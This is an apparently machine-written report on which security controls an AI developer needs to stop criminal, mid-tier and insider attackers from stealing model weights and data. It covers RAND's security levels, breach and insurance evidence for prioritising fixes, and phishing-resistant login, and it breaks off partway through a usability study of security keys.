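# Security controls that stop criminal and mid-tier attackers, and what they cost an AI developer

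## Which attackers these controls must stop

An AI developer keeps valuable data on computers that staff, contractors and suppliers reach over the internet. It relies on security controls, meaning technical measures and working rules, to keep other people out. Intruders usually get past these controls by ordinary means, such as tricking an employee into typing a password into a fake login page, buying a login that malware copied from someone's laptop, finding an access key that a programmer left in public code, or coming in through a supplier with weaker defences.

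These controls must stop two kinds of attackers, both of whom use known techniques. Commodity attackers are criminals who use bought or widely available tools and pick whichever target is easy. Mid-tier attackers target a specific company. They include organized crime groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, such as an employee with a grudge. Companies in every industry face both, so an AI developer can borrow most of its defences from other companies, though it also holds model weights, which few of them have.

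### What a thief would take

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Thieves who copy them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves still need computing power to run the model, and RAND estimated that this costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They also need the model's architecture, the structure set before training, which they might be able to infer from the weights.

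A stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines, where the developer cannot watch its use or block dangerous requests. This is the main worry in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was concerned about people with basic technical training who might question a model over many sessions for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A developer also cannot undo a leak. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

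Model weights are probably hard to profit from for a criminal who only wants money, because they run to terabytes and a gang would need either the hardware to run them or a buyer who has it. Customer data, source code and unpublished research are smaller and easier to use for extortion. Access to the models is also worth stealing. Developers sell it through an API, which customers' programs use to send requests, and each customer is identified by a string of characters called an API key. Anyone who copies the key can run requests on the victim's account and sell that use to others. RAND left code and training data outside the scope of its report, and Anthropic mentions customer data and other intellectual property only as further concerns of its security program. A developer that based its defences on these two documents alone would therefore be designing them around the asset that ordinary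 criminals may want least.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorts hacking operations by their resources and skill into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. RAND matches each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to stop operations of that class.

| Attacker class | Who belongs to it | Level meant to stop it |
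|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | Many hobbyist hackers; more experienced ones who fire off attacks at random | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | Many professional hackers working alone; capable groups when the target is random or a low priority | SL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Many world-renowned criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
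| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies; the top cyber nations in work they can repeat over 100 times a year | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority | SL5 |

Commodity attackers correspond roughly to OC1 and OC2, and mid-tier attackers to OC3. Developers therefore need SL2 to stop opportunists and SL3 to stop gangs, spies and insiders who have chosen a specific target.

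RAND listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, from phishing to a military takeover of the building. It asked experts how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND then assigned each security measure to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. In one example from RAND's (2024) press release for the report, an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the best-resourced state has more than an 80 percent chance.

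These odds are for a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If a method worked one time in twenty, fifty independent attempts would have about a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, because if a system lacks a particular flaw, every attempt to exploit it fails. Even so, because the chances add up over many attempts, a large number of weak attackers can do as much damage as one strong attacker.

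RAND based the levels on expert judgement and did not test them by counting break-ins at companies that met them. It interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff of AI companies, and its scores are roughly the middle of their opinions. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. The scale is therefore best supported for the criminal and mid-tier attackers this report covers. RAND offers the benchmarks as guidance for security teams, not as a compliance standard.

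### The measures at SL2 and SL3

SL1 is what a careful small company might have: multi-factor login (a password plus a second proof of identity), regular software updates, commercial security products and basic training for new staff. SL2 keeps all of that and adds, among other things:

- The company stores weights only on servers, encrypts them in storage and on the move, and keeps track of every copy on its network.
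- People who do anything sensitive with the weights log in with a hardware security key, a small device that proves identity by cryptography, and the system records each such action.
- Technical staff install updates frequently, run email security tools, encrypt disks and keep guests off the work network.
- The security team reviews the defences of vendors and suppliers, and every employee repeats security training periodically.
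- Outsiders test the company's security, a bug bounty pays strangers who report flaws, and qualified responders are available at all times.

Most of these controls are ordinary, but they are hard to apply everywhere, and an intruder needs only one server or account that the company overlooked. RAND treats different kinds of attack as separate paths to the weights, so extra spending on one path does not make up for a gap on another. SL2 also assumes that employees are honest, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

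At SL3 the defender assumes that the attacker already has something: a staff badge, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, or a better knowledge of the system than the people who built it. The main additions follow from that assumption:

- Weights sit in central, restricted storage, and authorized staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult.
- Sensitive access needs the approval of more than one person.
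- People and automated tools look for abnormal behaviour, compare machines with a known clean configuration and set up honeypots, which are decoys that no honest user has reason to touch.
- An insider-threat program covers staff, and suppliers' security has to match the company's own.
- An elite outside team, with ample money and sight of the design and code, attacks the company and also tests what an insider could do.
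- Two independent layers of security stand between an attacker and the weights.

RAND put outside gangs and disloyal employees in one class because defending against either costs about the same. The defenses overlap only partly, and the SL3 list includes both sets. A developer worried only about gangs could leave out some of the insider controls, but this would also weaken its defense against gangs, since a gang that has stolen an employee's login looks much like an insider.

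### Two other statements of the bar

Anthropic ties its security to what its models can do. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required "AI Safety Level 2" (ASL-2) security for models below certain thresholds of dangerous ability. That level should thwart most opportunistic attackers, so it comes close to SL2. More capable models needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic first applied in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. Anthropic replaced this version of the policy in February 2026.

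Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programs that attack broadly without singling Anthropic out. This nearly matches RAND's OC3 category, except on insiders. Anthropic promises robust controls only against "basic" insider risk, meaning people with no permanent or temporary access to systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and falls outside the standard. RAND makes no such exception, so an engineer who works with the weights every day and decides to sell them falls within SL3 but not ASL-3. Some of Anthropic's controls, such as requiring a second person's approval, would still hinder that engineer, so in practice Anthropic may protect against more than its stated scope requires.

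Neither standard covers an intelligence service trying to steal from one particular developer. Such a service can stockpile zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, while a criminal group might find one. It can also recruit employees without revealing itself. RAND describes recruiters who pose as supporters of the employee's cause, and others who train a candidate for years before the candidate applies for a job. Eight of RAND's 38 attack methods are probably feasible for OC4 or OC5 but not for OC1 to OC3. Anthropic also excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Stopping attackers this strong requires different hardware and much more inconvenience.

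The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models the law classes as carrying systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory.

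The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has each signatory write its own "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences should stop. These include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and may soon do. This minimum is therefore close to SL3, though it does not sort insiders by access as Anthropic does. Each developer decides what to defend against beyond that minimum.

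An appendix lists the measures in five groups: general security, protection of unreleased weights, hardening of the software that handles them, insider threats, and checks that these measures work. Some entries set exact requirements, such as encryption with at least 256-bit security and a review at least every six months of who and what may reach the weights. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but must justify the change in its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the code. The signatory's report must also describe how far its security follows outside guidance, and the chapter gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance.

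The EU list does not match SL3 exactly. It includes integrity tests of staff and, where appropriate, confidential computing, which shields data inside the processor during computation. RAND does not call for either until SL4. The list's omissions matter more for stopping ordinary attackers. It includes multi-factor login but does not specify the hardware keys that RAND wants at SL2, so one-time codes, which a fake login page can capture, would satisfy it. It also omits reviews of vendors' security. A developer could adopt every listed measure and still be exposed to phishing and attacks through vendors, two of the most common ways attackers get in.

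The security commitment lapses for any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. That makes sense for weights, because a thief gains nothing by stealing a model when a better one is free. But the company's customer data would be no less exposed.

### An intrusion in four steps

Anthropic divides attacks into three phases. The attacker gains initial access, then moves through the network or gains more permissions, then finds the target and steals it. Splitting the last phase in two gives four points at which a control can act.

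The intruder first has to get in. Suppose an engineer follows a link in a message to a copy of the company's login page and enters a password and a one-time code. The fake site passes both to the real page within seconds, and the attacker is logged in. Phishing-resistant authentication blocks this step because the engineer logs in with a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine site, so the fake site receives nothing the attacker can reuse.

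An attacker may bypass the login page. Malware called an infostealer copies saved passwords, keys and session tokens from a computer. A session token is the data that keeps a user logged in, and an attacker who has one may not need a password. Software allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run on company computers, stops much of this, but it doesn't protect employees' personal computers. According to RAND, the breach of the password manager LastPass began through a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years. Attackers can also get in through connected apps, which are outside programs with standing permission to read or act in a company's accounts, without involving an employee at the time of the attack.

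Once inside, the intruder has the engineer's access and tries to reach other systems. Shared documents, chat logs and code often contain long-lived credentials, meaning passwords or keys that work for months or until someone cancels them, and each may open another system. Least privilege limits this spread by giving each person and program only the access needed for the current task, and short-lived credentials expire before a thief can make much use of them.

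The intruder then requests the target. If the target is the model weights, two-party authorization requires a second person to approve the request. If that fails, an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, can slow the transfer of terabytes of weights enough for someone to notice.

If each of the four steps had a control that stopped four attempts in five, and the controls failed independently, about one attempt in 600 would succeed. In practice, controls often fail together. An attacker with a stolen administrator's account might be able to approve their own requests, switch off the logs and lift the cap, which is why RAND insists that the two layers at SL3 be independent.

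The last two controls also do little to protect small amounts of information. RAND notes that an engineer can leave with a model architecture memorized, and a customer list or a folder of code fits under almost any cap on outgoing data. Hundreds of employees may need to read such files for their daily work, so requiring a second approval for each request would halt that work. Protecting the data that most criminals want therefore depends almost entirely on keeping intruders out and limiting what a single stolen login can open.

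## Choosing what to fix first from breach and insurance data

A security team cannot put every control on RAND's SL2 and SL3 lists in place at once, so it has to choose an order. It can use breach investigators' counts of how intruders got in, and insurers' and academics' comparisons of firms that use a control with firms that do not.

### How intrusions began in 2025

Verizon's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report draws on the telecoms company's own cases and those shared by police, incident responders and security companies. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, according to PT Security's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Verizon (2026) found that 31 percent of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability, or software flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* puts the previous year's share at 20 percent. Stolen logins, previously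 the most common way in, accounted for 13 percent, and eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* adds that people played some part in 62 percent of breaches, a figure that overlaps with the others.

Verizon's sample is large but not random. Contributors report what they see among their own clients, so the shares can change when the mix of contributors changes, even if attackers behave as before. Some contributors also have a commercial interest. For example, Tenable, which supplied data on flaws and patching, sells tools for finding flaws.

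Companies call in Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, after serious intrusions. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025. Software flaws were the most common way in here too, at 32 percent, followed by voice phishing, in which an attacker phones an employee or the help desk and pretends to be someone else. These shares cover only the cases in which investigators could identify the way in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A login with a stolen password probably leaves fewer traces than a hacked server, so the figures may understate the role of stolen passwords. SecurityWeek reports that a further 10 percent of cases fall under "prior compromise", where the attacker got in through an earlier intrusion, but the label doesn't specify how that earlier intrusion began.

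Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) contains two counts for the second half of 2025 that differ sharply. One covers incidents on Google's own cloud platform, and Google warns that it reflects only a subset of what it observed. The other covers Mandiant's cases in all major clouds and in SaaS (software that companies rent and use over the web).

| Count | Began with a software flaw | Began with a login or a deceived employee |
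|---|---|---|
| Verizon, breaches of all kinds | 31% | 13% (stolen logins only) |
| Mandiant, targeted attacks of all kinds | 32% | 26% (voice phishing 11, stolen logins 9, email phishing 6) |
| Google Cloud, incidents on its own platform | 44.5% | 27.2% (weak or missing credentials) |
| Google Cloud, Mandiant's cloud and SaaS cases | 2% | 83% (all identity problems, including stolen app tokens) |

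The gap between 44.5 and 2 percent probably comes from what each count includes. Anyone who rents a server can leave outdated software on it, and automated attacks soon find it. Google saw criminals installing coin miners, which create cryptocurrency at the victim's expense, about 48 hours after the disclosure of a flaw in a popular web framework. In Mandiant's cloud cases, intruders went after data 73 percent of the time. An AI developer is exposed to both kinds of attack. Its mail, documents and code usually sit in SaaS, where the supplier patches the software, so attackers go after logins instead. The developer has to patch its own research and product servers.

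None of these shares measures how well a control works, because the counts leave out companies that attackers tried and failed to enter. Weak credentials fell from 47.1 to 27.2 percent of incidents on Google's platform within half a year, and Google suggests its stricter defaults may be the reason. If so, the drop is a reason to protect logins, even though it makes them look less important. The share of incidents involving software flaws rose over the same period, but it is hard to tell by how much, because Google gives 2.9 percent as the earlier figure both for all software flaws and for one type of flaw.

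### What firms with fewer claims have in common

To learn whether a control helps, a researcher needs firms that were not breached as well as firms that were. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, has both among its clients. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, analysts matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of US insurance claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each yes-or-no question they calculated a "signal strength":

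signal strength = (chance of a claim without the control) ÷ (chance of a claim with it)

A value of 2 means that firms without the control made claims, or reported incidents that might lead to one, twice as often.

| Control | Signal strength | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on every system ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on desktops | 2.92 | 35% |
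| Advanced security software on each computer | 2.23 | 82% |
| Security monitoring with alerts | 2.19 | 88% |
| A target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing tests for staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| A target of patching critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

Hardening has by far the highest score, but that score depends on the 4 percent of firms that lacked it. In a sample of 1,000 that would be 40 firms, and a firm that skips something nearly every other firm does is probably unusual in other ways. Limiting administrator rights leaves much more room for improvement, because 65 percent of firms don't do it. If the ratios were purely causal, extending the control to those firms would prevent more than half of all claims. That is hard to believe of a single control on desktops, so part of its score must come from something else about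 the firms that use it.

Multi-factor login scored low. Firms that required it for remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data scored 1.44. The question about administrator accounts scored 0.85 on its own, so firms with that protection made claims more often. Marsh treats the 0.85 as no discernible effect and concludes that companies need multi-factor login everywhere.

By 2025 most firms had basic security tools, so owning them no longer set a firm apart. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that adoption of endpoint detection, which watches each computer for signs of an intruder, had risen from 82 to 91 percent. Marsh McLennan therefore measured how thoroughly firms used their controls. Its *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) links each additional 25 percent of computers under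 endpoint detection with a 10 percent lower chance of a breach. It also links phishing-resistant login with a 9 percent lower chance of a breach than other multi-factor login. Firms that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13 percent less likely to suffer a serious incident. These effects are far smaller than those found in 2023, partly because the new questions compare good practice with better practice.

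Broader reviews support part of this order. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) covered 128 measured effects from 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from academia. The studies' designs differed too much to average their results, so the reviewers looked for controls that repeatedly ranked high. Reducing the attack surface (everything an outsider can reach) came first, and speed of patching came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers with one unfixed critical flaw were 33 percent more likely to make a claim, and those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. Another insurer, At-Bay, recorded claims from 0.19 percent of firms running Microsoft's email server themselves, against 0.14 percent with Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07 percent with Google's. A developer that uses cloud email already has this advantage.

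Multi-factor login puzzled the reviewers because it blocked nearly all takeovers in studies of single accounts but ranked last among the eleven controls that Marsh tested. The reviewers suggest that companies apply it unevenly, or that Marsh's larger clients face attackers who can get around it.

The British government's evidence is for a bundle of five basic controls, covered by its Cyber Essentials certificate: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, access control and malware protection. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which consultants conducted for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organizations that had never held one. Of the holders, 82 percent were confident that the controls protect against common threats. But organizations without the certificate were about as confident in their own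 security, and the evaluators suspected overconfidence, so the survey is weak evidence about actual break-ins. The evaluation's best evidence on outcomes is that certified organizations made 80 percent fewer insurance claims in 2022 than others on the same policy.

### Where these comparisons go wrong

Firms that adopt one control tend to be careful in other ways, which can make a useless control look good. Suppose half of all firms are careful and half careless, and that 5 percent of the careful ones and 15 percent of the careless ones make a claim each year. If 90 percent of the careful firms and 30 percent of the careless ones buy a product that does nothing, buyers will make claims at a rate of 7.5 percent and non-buyers at 13.75 percent, a signal strength of 1.83. Half of the top ten controls in Marsh's 2023 list had a lower signal strength.

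This effect seems to explain some of the published results. In Marsh's data, patching high-severity flaws quickly scored better than patching critical flaws quickly, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. A likely reason is that firms able to patch the lesser flaws within a week run everything well. The reviewers cite a study of ransomware (malware that locks files until the victim pays) in which 69 percent of victims with multi-factor login paid, against 81 percent of those without it. Multi-factor login does not restore locked files, so the reviewers attribute the difference to general competence. Rehearsing a response may be similar, since a drill cannot stop a break-in but may prompt a firm to fix other things.

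Cyber Essentials has the same problem. Fewer than 1 percent of eligible organizations held the certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, and those few chose to apply or needed it for a contract. A mandate would be a fairer test because reluctant firms would also have to join. The wealth manager St James's Place imposed one on its partner firms and reported about 80 percent fewer incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. That is encouraging, but the company measured its own results, and IASME runs the scheme.

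Other errors make good controls look weak. Attackers go after some firms harder, and those firms often buy more protection. The reviewers mention banks and other financial firms, which invest in the best controls and still suffer many attacks. Firms also report their own controls, often when they want insurance, and each false "yes" puts a poorly protected firm in the protected group. Marsh's patching questions cover only the firm's target. In 2025, 89 percent of firms had a target for critical flaws, but Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the organizations in Verizon's data took a median of more than a month to patch.

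Breach and insurance data leave out breaches that nobody notices. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) analyses a Canadian government survey in which 18 percent of firms reported an incident in 2021. Firms with one or two security employees were somewhat more likely to report one than firms with none, though the result is only marginally significant, and firms with no security measures were no more likely to report one than the rest. The simpler explanation is that specialists detect incidents other firms miss, since hiring one probably doesn't attract attacks. This gap matters more for an AI developer than for most companies. In 45 percent of Mandiant's cloud cases, the intruders took data without any immediate attempt at extortion, and a thief who quietly copies research code may never cause an insurance claim.

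*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, finds that over eight years the best quarter of cyber insurers had loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) on average 29 percent lower than the market. The paper credits both the controls these insurers require and their choice of customers. The lower losses therefore don't establish how much the controls help, because an insurer could also reduce its losses just by turning careless customers away.

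Woods and Böhme reviewed the academic studies in 2021 and judged that an answer to which controls reduce harm was "unavailable based on current evidence". The 2024 review gives more reason for optimism because it adds industry data and looks for results that recur. Its top two controls also appear in outside scans of firms' networks, which do not depend on firms answering questions honestly, and how these controls work is well understood. However, scans only cover internet-facing systems, so researchers have studied the controls on those systems most. Controls deeper inside a company may matter as much but lack data.

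### An order of work

The following order of fixes best fits the evidence for a developer that keeps its mail, documents and code in SaaS, rents its servers, logs staff in with a password and a phone code, and has left most permissions at the supplier's defaults.

| Order | Work | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing-resistant login for everyone, administrators first, and strict identity checks before the help desk resets an account | Strong for single accounts, mixed for whole firms; cloud entry data point clearly here |
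| 2 | List everything the internet can reach, close what nobody needs, enforce secure settings automatically and patch exploited flaws within days | The best firm-level evidence, though nearly all of it is correlation |
| 3 | Take administrator rights off everyday accounts and put endpoint detection on every computer | Moderate; mostly Marsh's data |
| 4 | Replace long-lived keys and cut the access of connected apps | Entry data only; no broad study has compared this with other controls |
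| 5 | Watch alerts day and night and rehearse the response | Moderate, but careful firms probably account for part of the effect |
| 6 | Improve phishing training beyond the basics | Weak |
| Separate track | Restrict access to the weights and cap outgoing data | Expert judgement; no claims data |

Login security ranks only slightly ahead of exposed systems and patching, which would come first on firm-level evidence alone. Login comes first here because the large majority of cloud intrusions aimed at data began with identity compromise, and because this developer's suppliers already patch much of its software. A developer that runs many internet-facing servers of its own should reverse the order. Either way, a team can close unused services in the first week without waiting for new login hardware.

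Speed matters more than completeness in patching. According to research cited in the review, attackers ever exploit only about 5 percent of known flaws, so a rule to patch everything at once wastes effort. A team can start with the US government's public list of flaws that attackers are already using. PT Security reports that organizations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on that list. Google recommends a temporary block within 24 hours and the full patch within 72.

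*Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, from Indiana University's cybersecurity research center (CACR), scores each safeguard by how many of three outside studies with published methods recommended it. Three of the twelve safeguards it selected concern multi-factor login. Others cover secure settings, restricted administrator accounts and the removal of unapproved software, which supports the first three places in the table. The clearest disagreement with the insurance data is that the twelve do not include patching ordinary software.

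Work further down the table should not wait until the earlier work is perfect, but a security certificate is no reason to skip the early steps. Of 53 organizations in the British evaluation that held ISO 27001, an international security standard, but not Cyber Essentials, 42 percent said they met only some of the five basic controls.

Breach and insurance data don't measure the value of the controls on the weights, so their priority depends on how much harm a stolen model could do. A developer whose models might help someone build a biological weapon should start on them at the same time as the first row, since it cannot take back a leaked model. A developer with weaker models can put them after the fourth row, because a thief would gain more from its customer data and keys.

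## Moving every login to phishing-resistant authentication

Phishing-resistant login comes first in that order of work, but RAND's SL2 list requires hardware keys only for sensitive work with the weights. That leaves out most of the accounts criminals want, because an ordinary employee's login usually opens mail, shared documents and code. The developer therefore has to cover every login, including those of contractors and people who rarely use their accounts.

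### How a fake site relays a login

Many companies ask for a one-time code as well as a password. An authenticator app on the employee's phone shares a secret with the login server, and each combines it with the current time to calculate the same short code, which usually changes every 30 seconds. A thief who has only an old password can't calculate the code. But the server accepts a valid code whether it came straight from the employee or through someone else.

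In July 2022 attackers tried to exploit this at Cloudflare, an internet security company, which published a detailed account. According to Cloudflare (2022), they registered a web address that joined its name to that of Okta, the supplier of its staff login page. Less than 40 minutes later, at least 76 employees received text messages with a link to that address, all within a minute. The link opened a copy of the Okta page, built to work like this:

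1. The employee types a username and password into the fake page.
2. The page forwards them at once to the attacker through Telegram, a messaging service.
3. The attacker enters them on the real login page, which asks for a one-time code.
4. The fake page asks the employee for the code and forwards that too.
5. The attacker enters the code before it expires, and the real site logs the attacker in.

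Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on a phishing page, and the attacker tried them on the real login page. The attacker could not log in without a physical security key, which Cloudflare requires for all its applications. Because the attack stopped there, Cloudflare had to infer its later steps.

### Why a FIDO2 key refuses the fake site

Cloudflare's keys follow FIDO2, an open login standard from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group. A FIDO2 login, often called a passkey, uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key produces signatures, which anyone with the matching public key can check but not produce. The private key may be stored in a small USB device, in a protected chip inside a phone or laptop, or in a cloud account that copies it to all of a person's devices.

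*Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, 2016) describes the original design, which Google developed and the FIDO Alliance standardized. When an employee registers a device with a site, the device creates a new key pair just for that site. It ties the pair to the site's web address, which the browser supplies, and sends the site only the public key.

At each login the site sends a challenge, a random value that it has never used before. The browser passes the challenge to the device, together with the address of the site it is actually connected to. If the address doesn't match the registered one, the device refuses. If it matches, the device waits for the employee's touch and then produces:

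signature = Sign(private key; site address, touch confirmed, counter, challenge)

The site checks the signature with the public key it has on file. The counter goes up with every login, so a drop may mean that someone has cloned the device.

If the attacker repeats the relay, the fake page forwards the real site's challenge to the employee's browser. The browser reports the fake site's address, for which the device holds no key, so the attacker gets no signature. Even an employee who is completely fooled can't help the attacker, because there is no code to type or read out over the phone. The attacker can't reuse an old signature either, because it covers an old challenge. Lang and colleagues designed the protocol on the assumption that most users would fall for a good imitation.

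Phishing-resistant authentication protects only the login. It does not stop an attacker who copies the session token afterwards or controls the employee's computer. The page that imitated Cloudflare's login was designed to then download AnyDesk, a remote-control program, onto visitors' machines. None of the employees reached that step, and Cloudflare says its security software would have blocked the installation. At a company without such software, the attacker could have installed AnyDesk and waited for the employee to log in with the security key.

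### Codes, prompts, passkeys and hardware keys

| Method | Can a fake site relay it? | Another way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | Yes | Persuade the phone company to move the number to another phone, or break into the company that delivers the texts |
| Code from an app | Yes, but only for a minute or so | Add another device to the victim's app account |
| Push prompt ("Is this you?") | Yes, if the employee taps yes | Send prompts until a tired employee accepts one |
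| Synced passkey | No | Take over the cloud account that holds the copies |
| Hardware key | No | Steal the key and learn its PIN |

Codes also depend on the companies that deliver or generate them. The attackers who targeted Cloudflare also breached Twilio, which sends text messages for other businesses and owns the authenticator app Authy. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), they registered extra devices on the accounts of 93 Authy users, which would let them generate those users' codes. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* reports that Twilio was one of two services carrying Okta's text codes, and that Okta switched to another provider after learning of the breach.

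A push prompt can show the device and location of a login attempt for the employee to check. This helps less when an attacker connects through a server in the expected country, as Cloudflare's attackers did with a VPN service whose servers appeared to be in or near Toronto and Washington.

Synced passkeys resist relaying as well as hardware keys do, and an employee who loses a phone doesn't lose the login. Their weakness is the cloud account that stores the copies. If a work passkey syncs to an employee's personal account, the company's security depends partly on how that provider handles account recovery. A company could reasonably give administrators hardware keys and let other staff use passkeys that stay on company laptops or sync only to accounts the company controls. This advice is based on how the methods work, because the takeover studies below did not measure synced passkeys.

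### What the takeover studies measured

The best-known figures are several years old and come from *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), which studied Google accounts between February and May 2018. When someone logged in from an unfamiliar place, Google asked for further proof of identity. The researchers identified attackers by other means and counted how often they passed these challenges. The phishing sample began with 400,000 accounts whose working passwords criminals had stolen, and included 50,867 cases in which Google had challenged a suspected phisher. The sample for targeted attacks was 453 challenges on 214 accounts.

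Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service between April and September 2022. They found 7,861 accounts with a second factor where an attacker had tried a leaked password.

| Method | Google: phishers blocked | Google: targeted attackers blocked | Microsoft: leaked-password attacks blocked |
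|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) | 98.3% |
| Code from an app | 94% (±7) | Too few cases | 99.0% |
| Push prompt | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) | 99.0% |
| Hardware key | 100% (±28) | 2 of 2 | Not reported |

Codes did well in these studies mainly because few attackers tried to relay them. A criminal trying a list of stolen passwords hasn't lured the employee to a fake page that asks for the code, so even a weak second factor stops the attempt. The fake page in the 2022 campaign relayed the codes that employees entered, and a code protects against that kind of attack only if the employee doesn't fall for the page. Relaying tools have probably spread since these studies, in which case codes would do worse today.

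The column for targeted attackers is the most relevant to an AI developer. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) describes criminals who offered to break into a single account for about $750 and would keep sending messages to the target for more than a month. It estimates that only one user in a million faced such attackers, but staff with access to valuable models and data are likely to be among those users. No user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation.

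The 100 percent for hardware keys is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 28-point margin of error implies only about a dozen phishing attempts. A defence that failed one time in ten would still stop all twelve attempts more than a quarter of the time. Confidence in hardware keys comes mostly from how they work and from the experience of companies that have used them at scale.

In the largest case, Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it made security keys mandatory in early 2017. This is Google's own account, and it covers only takeovers that someone noticed. It is still some evidence for keys, because Google had previously relied on one-time codes and attackers constantly target it.

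The 2022 campaign comes closest to a comparison between companies. It hit more than 130 organizations and appeared to be financially motivated, according to SecurityWeek, so these were the kind of attackers that SL3 should stop. At Twilio, some employees entered their details on fake Okta pages, and the attackers reached internal tools and data belonging to 209 customers. At Cloudflare, the attackers failed to get in. The two companies differed in more than their logins, and Twilio doesn't say how many employees fell for the messages. But Cloudflare's records include login attempts in which the attacker had the right password and failed only at the security key, which is direct evidence that the key stopped them.

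Meyer and colleagues also estimated the benefit of any second factor across all Microsoft business accounts, scaling up from a sample of suspicious logins that a team reviewed by hand. They estimated that attackers took over 0.0079 percent of accounts with a second factor and 1.0071 percent of those without, a reduction of 99.2 percent. Better-run organizations probably account for part of that difference.

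Companies see less benefit than these account figures suggest, as Marsh McLennan's insurance data showed, partly because an attacker can try many employees' accounts and needs to get into only one. In Microsoft's leaked-password sample, 1.44 percent of attacks got past the second factor. At that rate, an attacker with working passwords for 100 employees of one company has about a 77 percent chance of getting into at least one account, if the attempts are independent. The small advantage that Marsh found for phishing-resistant login over other multi-factor login is harder to reconcile with the Cloudflare case. Incomplete coverage could explain some of the discrepancy, and so could attackers who get in without going through a login page.

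### Security keys in daily use

Companies often hesitate because they expect staff to find security keys a nuisance. Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski (2025), in *From TOTPs to Security Keys*, tested this in spring 2024 with 34 employees of a medium-sized German IT company. For one week the employees logged in as usual, with a password and a one-time code. For the next four they used a USB key instead, unlocking it with a PIN for two weeks and a fingerprint for the other two, in random order.

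| | Password and code | Key with PIN | Key with fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average login time in the logs | 21.6 s | 19.6 s | 16.5 s |
| Average time employees thought it took | 26.3 s | 14.6 s | 11.6 s |
| Satisfied or extremely satisfied | 21% | 59% | 70% |

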